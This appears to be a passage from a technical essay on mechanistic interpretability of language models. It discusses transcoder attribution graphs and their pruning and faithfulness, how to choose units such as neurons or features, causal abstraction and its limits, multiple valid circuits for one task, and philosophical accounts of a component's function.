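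- At every layer and position, they add a fixed error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.
- They freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values in the original run.

The copy then reproduces every activation and logit exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, even for a badly trained transcoder. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

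### Nodes, edges and paths

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a virtual weight. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from what the source writes to what the target reads, whether the route runs straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge is 3.

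The virtual weight is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the source's activation, so an edge is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. This calculation is exact within the copy because freezing attention and normalisation makes everything between features linear. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input before the threshold, apart from constant terms. Using the copy to draw conclusions about the original model introduces approximation.

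Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that replicated the method, describe a simple graph from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. The graph also contained shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin, which an accuracy score could not have distinguished from the route through Texas.

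A full graph can have millions of edges even on a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They put the edges into a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source, replace every entry with its absolute value, and divide each row by its sum. The total influence along paths of every length is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Here A covers direct edges, A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three steps, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops. A node's influence is its entry in the row of B for the output logit, or the average of its entries for several logits, weighted by their probabilities.

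By default, the procedure keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of this influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 1/10 of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges. On one acronym prompt, it left 55 nodes.

### What the influence score leaves out

Taking absolute values hides whether a node raises or lowers a logit. For example, if three nodes contribute +5, −4 and +1 to a logit, for a total of 2, their absolute values are 5, 4 and 1, which no longer show that the second node lowers the logit.

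| Node | Contribution | Influence | Logit without the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Y | −4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Z | +1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Y has a negative effect on the output, but its influence is four times that of Z, which has a positive effect. Someone reading the influence column would count Y among the main contributors.

Longer paths can make this worse. Suppose a fourth node, W, supplies all of Y's input and half of Z's, and that Y and Z respond in proportion to their inputs. W's influence is 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, nearly as large as X's. Its signed contribution is −4 + 0.5 = −3.5, so the output would be much stronger without W.

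Dividing by the row sum also removes information about size. Contributions of +0.05, −0.04 and +0.01 give the same three influence scores. If a feature receives +100 from one source and −99 from another, each source gets about half the credit for the feature's later effects, although together they add only 1. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give X 0.83, Z 0.17 and Y 0. This ranks the supporters properly but leaves out the suppressor.

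These losses affect the influence scores, and therefore which nodes remain after pruning, but the remaining edges keep their signs, so a researcher can still see that the edge from Y is negative. Matryoshka attribution trained on the logit difference would probably rank Y last, while the influence score ranks it second. Both ranks are correct, because the first measures support for an answer and the second measures involvement in producing it.

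In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer two separate scores. Effectiveness measures the size of a weight's effect on the output, and helpfulness, which is signed, distinguishes useful weights from harmful ones. Signed scores can cancel out when they are added together. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) note this problem in *DifFRACT*, where they sum a feature's contributions over all the positions in an image.

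### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is unexplained error. Each node's incoming influence adds up to 1, so all the influence on a logit originates in either token embeddings or error nodes. The replacement score is the share that originates in embeddings. The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence.

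Suppose a chain has three steps and errors supply 20% of the input at each step. Its completeness is 0.8, but its replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because errors enter at every step.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78 but replacement fell to 0.37. Path length could explain most of this gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Keeping 80% of the influence at each step leaves about 60% after 2.3 steps, while keeping 78% leaves about 40% after 3.7 steps.

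Errors can also make a graph useless. When a user asked for password-stealing malware in scrambled capital letters, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

A low error share shows that the features account for the activations, but it doesn't show that they do so in the same way as the model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs of 20 prompts and ablated each feature in the original model. A feature's influence on the logits predicted the resulting KL divergence better than its activation or its direct edge to the logits did. They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured change in the second feature when they ablated the first, and found an average rank correlation of 0.72.

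That is good evidence that the graphs find interactions that matter, but the test was lenient in two ways. Both quantities were absolute values, so reversing every sign in a graph would not have changed the correlation. The ablations also kept attention fixed, as the graphs do. Ameisen and colleagues note that an experiment is then almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because both use the same linear weights. Only the indirect effects, through other features, really test the graph.

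In their hardest test, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original, then compared how the changes spread. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over further layers. The predicted direction of the effects became less accurate gradually, but their predicted size could be far off, especially with larger transcoders. They suspect this happens because the frozen normalisation no longer scales down a residual stream that has grown too large. They froze attention in the original model too, so these figures leave out any error from ignoring changes in attention.

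The case studies look more successful than this, partly because they used stronger interventions. To change the output noticeably, Ameisen and colleagues often set features to negative multiples of their activations and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. JumpReLU never produces negative activations here, so these interventions risk creating artefacts, as any unnatural value does.

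### The step that frozen attention hides

Some attribution graphs fail to explain an output even when their features are accurate. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", induction heads predict "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Haiku's attribution graph had edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and the "Sally" logit, but it did not show why the model attended to "Sally". The match between the two "Aunts" affects the output through the attention weights, which the graph holds fixed.

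A model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where option B was 1945. The attribution graph traced this answer back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Further investigation found three features that seemed to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that they were crucial.

In both cases the graph gives its highest scores to the route that carries the answer and leaves out the step that selects it. The same may happen less obviously in other graphs. When the 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word mainly affects where heads attend.

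The missing step is harder to include because an attention score is a product. It depends on how well a query from the position receiving information matches a key from the position that might provide it, so credit belongs to pairs of features. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained transcoders for the queries and keys of GPT-2, with about 10 to 20 features active per token. With 15 active features on each side, a single attention score involves 225 pairs.

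Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. In Haiku, features for known people suppress a set of "can't answer" features, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Activation patching starts with this kind of comparison, which a graph of one prompt lacks.

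### Chains that the transcoder collapses

The cross-layer transcoder can also change the causal structure. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model repeatedly amplifies a piece of information to keep it readable by later layers.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1, which could write directly to every later layer. This makes the graph easier to read and removes features that do little more than pass a signal along but would otherwise each get a high score.

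But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph cannot show this, so if the original model works this way, that graph misrepresents where the answer comes from. A researcher might conclude that layer 1 produces the answer and be surprised when ablating a middle layer prevents the model from giving it.

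### Tests on other models

Other groups have since reproduced the method. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and reported replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than the 18-layer model's, but they come from different models and prompts. Attention is still frozen in these graphs.

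Mazur and colleagues tested interventions on an image generator, FLUX.1, to correct the colour of objects that the model habitually drew in one colour. Human raters compared images made with and without an intervention, without knowing which was which. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they tended to be active together. Everything except the MLP layer containing the changed feature ran as in the original model, so these results are better evidence about that model than a test inside the copy. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, ran all their interventions on Gemma 3 4B with the transcoders in place, so their results mainly confirm how the copy works.

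The replacement and original models can agree much more often than Ameisen and colleagues' 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. The study takes this to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model. The high agreement does make that explanation less likely, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs is a behavioural test, which two different mechanisms can pass equally well.

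A stricter test compares the derivatives of the transcoder and the MLP layer, to check whether they respond alike to small changes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) did this for six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity to the original derivatives was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons. Features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for almost all of the match. The other features, which are the ones that make transcoders attractive, scored only about 0.1 in most layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy, penalising differences in derivatives during training.

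The evidence on compounding errors is mixed. In image classifiers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing a few late layers did little harm, but replacing all layers at all positions was harmful. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reported better results with transcoders trained to reproduce a reasoning model. Replacing only some layers always changed the output less than replacing all of them, so later layers were not compensating for errors in earlier ones. This result depended on an extra training term called a bridging loss. Without it, internal activations still matched closely, but models that mixed original and replacement layers did much worse.

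### Supporting an answer and selecting it

A feature can have a high influence score without being specific to the answer. The 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the graph for this completion had two main routes. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other ran from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football".

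Both routes support "basketball" and so influence it, but only the second helps to choose between sports. Subtracting each feature's contribution to "football" from its contribution to "basketball" would show this difference, because the contributions of general sport features would largely cancel. The standard influence score takes absolute values and then averages over logits, so it cannot distinguish the two routes in this way.

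When simplifying their diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues often remove the general features by hand, such as the "boring" but necessary "this is a math problem" features. They suggest that future work could exclude features that are active on every prompt of a given type. Doing so would apply Waters's test for actual difference makers to a set of graphs.

The study of addition provides better evidence of specificity. When Haiku computed 36 + 59, one route handled the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9, and left most of the size route intact. But inhibiting the features for a final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The features clearly control the last digit, but not precisely enough to predict the result. This evidence comes from the interventions, which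 the researchers chose using the graph.

### One prompt at a time

Attribution graphs are weakest on stability, because each one describes a single input. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it computes x + y. They also warn that transcoders can "shatter" a pattern that spans many inputs. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits.

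Graphs with the same output may have little in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A feature with a high score on one such prompt might be inactive on another.

One way to get beyond single prompts is to study the virtual weights, since the part that runs directly along the residual stream is the same on every input. But millions of features share that stream, and many pairs with large weights between them are never active together. In Waters's terms, such a connection is only a potential difference maker. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This brings out more connections that make sense, but the result depends heavily on the texts sampled. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature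 that always suppresses another is never active alongside it.

The approach worked best in a narrow domain, the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. Across all 10,000 such sums, most of the virtual weights between the features involved were easy to interpret, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. This is evidence of stability, but only for addition.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from the larger aim behind this work, which was to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team announced a shift towards safety research that could yield benefits within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons also include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models.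 Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

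## Choosing the unit: heads, neurons, features or subspaces

A researcher has to divide a network into components before scoring them. One MLP layer can be treated as a single component, as thousands of neurons or as a space of directions, and a transcoder can redescribe it with millions of features. Each division gives different scores. Choosing between them is like choosing whether to cite "scarlet" or "red" as the cause when a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. Proportionality is therefore a natural test, and by that test a good unit includes the differences that matter to the output and leaves out the rest.

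Suppose a layer has three neurons, n₁, n₂ and n₃, each of which is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Later layers output the sum n₁ + n₂ and ignore n₃. On average, setting either n₁ or n₂ to zero lowers the output by 0.5, and setting the whole layer to zero lowers it by 1. We can't tell from the layer's score that n₃ is irrelevant, or from either neuron's score that later layers use only the sum.

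### Measuring the right grain

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, divide the mutual information between a cause and its effect by two different entropies:

specificity = I(Ĉ; E) / H(E)

proportionality = I(Ĉ; E) / H(Ĉ, E)

The second ratio equals one minus Bourrat's normalised variation of information. Gebharter and Eronen argue that it captures both of Woodward's requirements for a proportional description. The ratio falls if the description omits something that matters to the effect, because the effect is then still partly uncertain. It also falls if the description includes distinctions that make no difference to the effect, because the effect then leaves the exact state of the cause uncertain. The ratios for the three-neuron layer are as follows.

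| Unit | Mutual information | Specificity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ alone | 0.5 bits | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| n₁ and n₂ as a pair | 1.5 bits | 1 | 0.75 |
| Whole layer | 1.5 bits | 1 | 0.5 |
| The sum n₁ + n₂ | 1.5 bits | 1 | 1 |

Neither neuron alone is the proportionate cause, nor is the layer. With ten irrelevant neurons instead of one, the layer's proportionality would fall to 0.125, but its specificity would stay at 1. The pair isn't the proportionate cause either, because it distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1), which have the same effect.

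The right unit depends on what later layers do with the neurons. If those layers computed n₁ + 2n₂ instead, the four states of the pair would give four different outputs. The pair's proportionality would rise to 1, and the sum's would fall to 0.75.

Gebharter and Eronen prove that a coarser description can be more proportional than a finer one but never more specific, because the finer state already fixes the coarser one. Specificity alone therefore never gives a reason to reject the largest possible unit. Proportionality, however, can favor a description that is too coarse. In one of their examples, a cause has four equally likely states, and the effect occurs with probability 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively. Merging the first two states and the last two raises proportionality from 0.069 to 0.085, but it hides the difference between 0.5 and 0.8 and lowers specificity from 0.195 to 0.158.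 Merging only the last two states would lose no information about the effect, since its probability is the same in both, yet the resulting proportionality is 0.084, slightly lower than when both pairs are merged.

A better rule is to remove as much detail as possible without losing any influence. This combines maximising the mutual information with minimising the uncertainty about the cause given the effect, two aims that Pocheville and colleagues proposed in 2017, according to Gebharter and Eronen. The right grain is the coarsest description for which finer details make no difference. If we know that n₁ + n₂ = 1, for example, it doesn't matter which neuron supplied the 1.

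However, Gebharter and Eronen point out that exact irrelevance fails even if two ways of realising the same coarse state produce the effect with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69. A researcher applying this criterion to a trained network would have to decide how much lost influence is acceptable.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Many researchers adopted learned features because they expected circuits made of neurons to be large and hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the expectation about size on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked the units on 300 pairs of prompts for each version of the task, kept the top k and set the rest to their averages on 40 other pairs. If m is the average logit difference between the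 two verbs, then

faithfulness = [m(circuit intact, rest averaged) − m(all averaged)] / [m(full model) − m(all averaged)].

A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the same ratio computed with the circuit averaged and everything else intact, so a perfect circuit scores 0 on completeness.

Earlier comparisons used an MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream rather than the activations of its neurons. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but not to each output coordinate. Sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but the gap closed when the team replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which takes gradients through a linearised copy of the model. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and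 completeness.

This makes neurons a practical unit for this task, with no reconstruction error to account for, but each neuron may still not be a proportionate cause. For example, two hundred neurons could jointly carry one variable with two values, singular and plural. The proportionate unit would then be some function of all of them.

Scores for single neurons can also be a poor guide to what a set does. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched for small sets of numbers in the outputs of attention heads that, when changed, would make a model perform a task without being shown examples. Changing 1 to 64 of them was usually enough across 12 tasks and three models. For English-to-French translation, some of the 16 with the highest estimated effects lowered the logit of the right word. Pairs worked best when the two members changed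 by different amounts. Their method therefore adjusts the whole set repeatedly. Because it chooses these amounts by optimisation, it finds sets that can switch a task on, which need not be the sets that normally do.

The best unit also depends on the purpose. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey organised by type of component, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) list four criteria: using few components, covering many inputs, explaining little besides the behaviour in question, and staying faithful to the model. They add that an explanation has to be understandable, which matters less to someone who only wants to edit the model. Studies rarely measure the third criterion, which the survey calls selectivity, even though a set of enablers would fail it.

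### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Another approach is to start with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm and look for the units that carry it out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since we have its weights and can compute its activations, but that we lack a simpler account that is still true of the network. Their theory specifies when an algorithm provides such an account.

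The theory relies on an alignment, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines in two parts. The first assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and puts any leftover network variables in an unused group. The second translates the values of each group into values of the corresponding algorithm variable. Geiger and colleagues show that one can build such an abstraction with three operations, all illustrated by the three-neuron layer. Dropping n₃ removes a variable, treating n₁ and n₂ as a pair merges two variables, and treating (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same state merges two values. This leaves the sum, the same unit that proportionality selects.

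Whether an alignment holds is a matter of experiment. A common test task takes four objects and asks whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. One possible algorithm first computes L, whether the first two match, and R, whether the last two match, and then compares L with R. Suppose the base input is cat, cat, dog, dog and the source input is cat, dog, bird, bird. The test has three steps:

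1. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give L its value from the source input. L is now false and R is true, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".
2. Run the network on the base input, but copy in the activations aligned with L from its run on the source input.
3. Check whether the network also answers "no".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the two agree. The procedure is activation patching, with the resulting output compared to a prediction. A high score requires the output to change to the predicted answer, so a component that only disrupts the output when altered will score poorly.

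In the toy network, the obvious algorithm has one intermediate variable, the sum modulo 4. Aligning this variable with the selector gives 100% accuracy. Aligning it with the enabler gives 25%, because the enabler is "on" for both inputs, so swapping its value changes nothing, and the two inputs have the same sum only a quarter of the time. But aligning the variable with the relay also gives 100%, so the test does not establish where the network computes the sum.

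In real networks, a variable may lie along a direction that runs across many neurons. To find such a direction, distributed alignment search rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. It learns the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's. In the three-neuron layer, one rotated coordinate would be proportional to n₁ + n₂. Copying it from (1, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1.5, 0.5), which has the right sum but never occurs naturally, so this method can also produce artefacts.

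### When any algorithm fits

The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit of this kind, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text. It also assumes that at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and some activation leads to each possible output. Finally, the network needs enough neurons in the right order to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

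Under these assumptions, the map itself can implement the algorithm. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, look up what the algorithm would output and return an activation that makes the later layers give that answer. The agreement then comes from the map, regardless of the method the network uses.

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks. On the matching task, rotations aligned the algorithm well with the early layers of a small trained network but much less well with its third layer, which suggested that the variables occupied particular places. This apparent localisation disappeared with the nonlinear maps, which fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

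Sutter and colleagues found a stronger result on the indirect object task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose single intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet nonlinear maps made the algorithm agree almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. For the largest model, agreement was near-perfect throughout training with an eight-layer map, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

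Philosophers have long worried that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to this worry. Sutter and colleagues' alignments raise the problem even though they meet a requirement of the kind many had expected to solve it, that the mapping respect causes and counterfactuals.

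Using only linear maps reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable of the algorithm. In one task, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restricted, but they failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexible maps.

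### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A perfect score can have many sources even when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns logic gates such as AND and OR to the circuit's neurons. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and tested them against groups of neurons. Both algorithms aligned perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

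As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR has only four distinct inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. The number of valid explanations fell significantly when a network had to compute up to four logic gates at once, which suggests that more complex behaviour is compatible with fewer explanations. But the problem also occurs on larger tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

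### Two circuits for one language task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, mainly on the indirect object task. Their circuits consist of edges, the connections between components, and have to work with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either.

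Twenty such searches produced circuits averaging 929 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Each circuit contained about 3% of the available edges, and twenty random selections of that size would almost certainly share none. The 11 shared edges also achieved over 90% accuracy on their own. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no common core, but this looks more like a small core plus many other edges that vary between circuits.

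Chen and colleagues reduced the core to a three-edge circuit that predicted the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head L10H7, then to the output. In the intact model, L10H7 is a negative name mover, meaning it lowers the logit of the name it attends to, which is usually the right one. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information about where to attend and probably spreads its attention evenly. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more and leave "Mary", the right answer, ahead. If so, the circuit's accuracy is an artefact of zeroing everything else, which changed what the head does.

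Removing the three edges from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance, and new searches that excluded those edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Searches without the edges did succeed when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names. But the right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so these circuits may solve an easier problem that doesn't require detecting the repetition.

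The strictness of the criterion also affects how much circuits overlap. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair shared 6% of their edges under the first criterion and 34% under the second. Some of the apparent freedom in choosing a circuit therefore comes from requiring it to reproduce so little of the model's behavior.

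### Variation from the data and the method

Searches can also find different circuits even when researchers aren't looking for alternatives. In their work on interpretability as statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same set of prompts and searched for a circuit each time. The circuits differed in structure and didn't fully match the full model's behaviour, with an average error of 0.440. They were less stable in larger models.

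Part of this variation is noise in the scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares a widely used method based on integrated gradients with a new method, CEAP, on four GPT-2 and Pythia models. The circuits CEAP found on different samples overlapped at least as much as the older method's, and usually more, and they matched the full model about equally well. The study also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits. Averaging over templates can therefore combine several mechanisms into a unit that the model never uses as a whole.

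### How much of a neuron group matters

Researchers often demonstrate a finding by changing a chosen group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

The first group of neurons came from Qwen3-0.6B answering ten two-option questions about capitals. Zeroing the group reduced the logit difference between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on ten new questions. Replacing the group's activations with those from other capital questions, however, had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so the group behaves like an enabler, although the zeroing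 results would usually count as good evidence that the neurons help to find the capital.

Yavuz then used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made three models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. The full set of 12 was rarely needed. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model.

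In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. The pattern still makes sense, because many different small changes can reverse the answer when the logit difference is small. Whether a group of neurons looks like the only one that can change the answer therefore depends partly on the original logit difference.

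The groups had about the same effect on rephrased questions but at most about a tenth as much on questions about other subjects, so they are more specific than the first group. However, copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption. The neurons that favour "Simba" may also just carry the answer to the simpler question, since Yavuz copied their activations at the position where the model was about to give that answer.

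### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply to these results is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. They compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. Chen and colleagues similarly regard each circuit as one valid realisation among many.

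If we accept this reply, we can no longer claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism, so we can't infer that components outside it don't matter. The comparison with mechanics is also too favourable, because two circuits that share 4% of their edges may both reproduce the model's ordinary outputs but imply different results when someone removes a particular edge from the full model. Further interventions can therefore provide evidence against one of the circuits or show that the model uses both. Finding one circuit also gives only limited control over the model, because disabling it may not stop a behaviour that another circuit can sustain.

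The other reply is that researchers can justify limits on the alignment map. Attention heads and MLP layers begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can directly use information that lies along a direction. Information that takes an eight-layer network to extract is less obviously available to them. Sutter and colleagues' results give some support to limiting the map. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance, whereas the most powerful nonlinear maps fitted equally well before and after it learned. The nonlinear maps also failed on names that were absent from their training data, so testing on new names can expose a map that has memorised its examples.

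But the justification assumes that networks store information linearly, so an alignment found under that assumption isn't independent evidence for it. There is evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear search could miss those. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view for this task but say they can't formalize that intuition. They advise choosing the limits on the map case by case, so researchers have to defend their choice of map as well as the algorithm.

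## Telling a component that computes from one that passes information on

A component that has a high score and fits a plausible algorithm may still only pass on a result that another component computed. Researchers who call such a component "functionally meaningful" could mean different things, because philosophers define function in two main ways.

### Two accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound. Removing the heart stops both, but most people would say that only pumping is its function.

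Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, treats a part's function as the capacity that helps explain some capacity of the system containing it. The heart's capacity to pump helps explain the body's capacity to deliver oxygen to its tissues, but the sound the heart makes does not. A part's function therefore always depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. Cummins rejects the idea that naming a part's function explains why the part is there.

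Selected-effects accounts keep that idea. On these accounts, pumping is the heart's function because pumping helped earlier animals survive, which is why animals have hearts today. Millikan (2021) calls functions of this kind "proper functions" and considers it pointless to argue over which account is correct, since biologists can use both.

In a neural network, training would take the place of natural selection. Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors, so a component's selected function would be the effect that led training to give it its current weights. The parallel is loose, because training adjusts one network instead of selecting among many. A component could keep weights that were useful early in training but no longer do anything. It would then have a selected function but no function in Cummins's sense.

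A high score doesn't establish either that a component computes something or that it passes information on. Under Cummins's account, almost everything a working system relies on has some function. Even a calculator's battery and cable help to explain how it gives answers. A high ablation score is therefore not very informative until someone specifies what the component contributes. If the score is an artefact, the component may contribute nothing when the network runs normally.

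Under the selected-effects account, the score shows that a component has an effect now, but not that training produced the component because of that effect. Establishing the cause requires training experiments, such as the one in which GPT-2 developed no massive activations when its heads had another way to attend to nothing.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that understanding a part requires knowing what it contributes to the behaviour of the larger system. This is close to Cummins's account, and it suits most interpretability research, which aims to explain how a finished model works. The question is then whether a component contributes by computing information or by passing it on.

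### A perfect score that shows nothing

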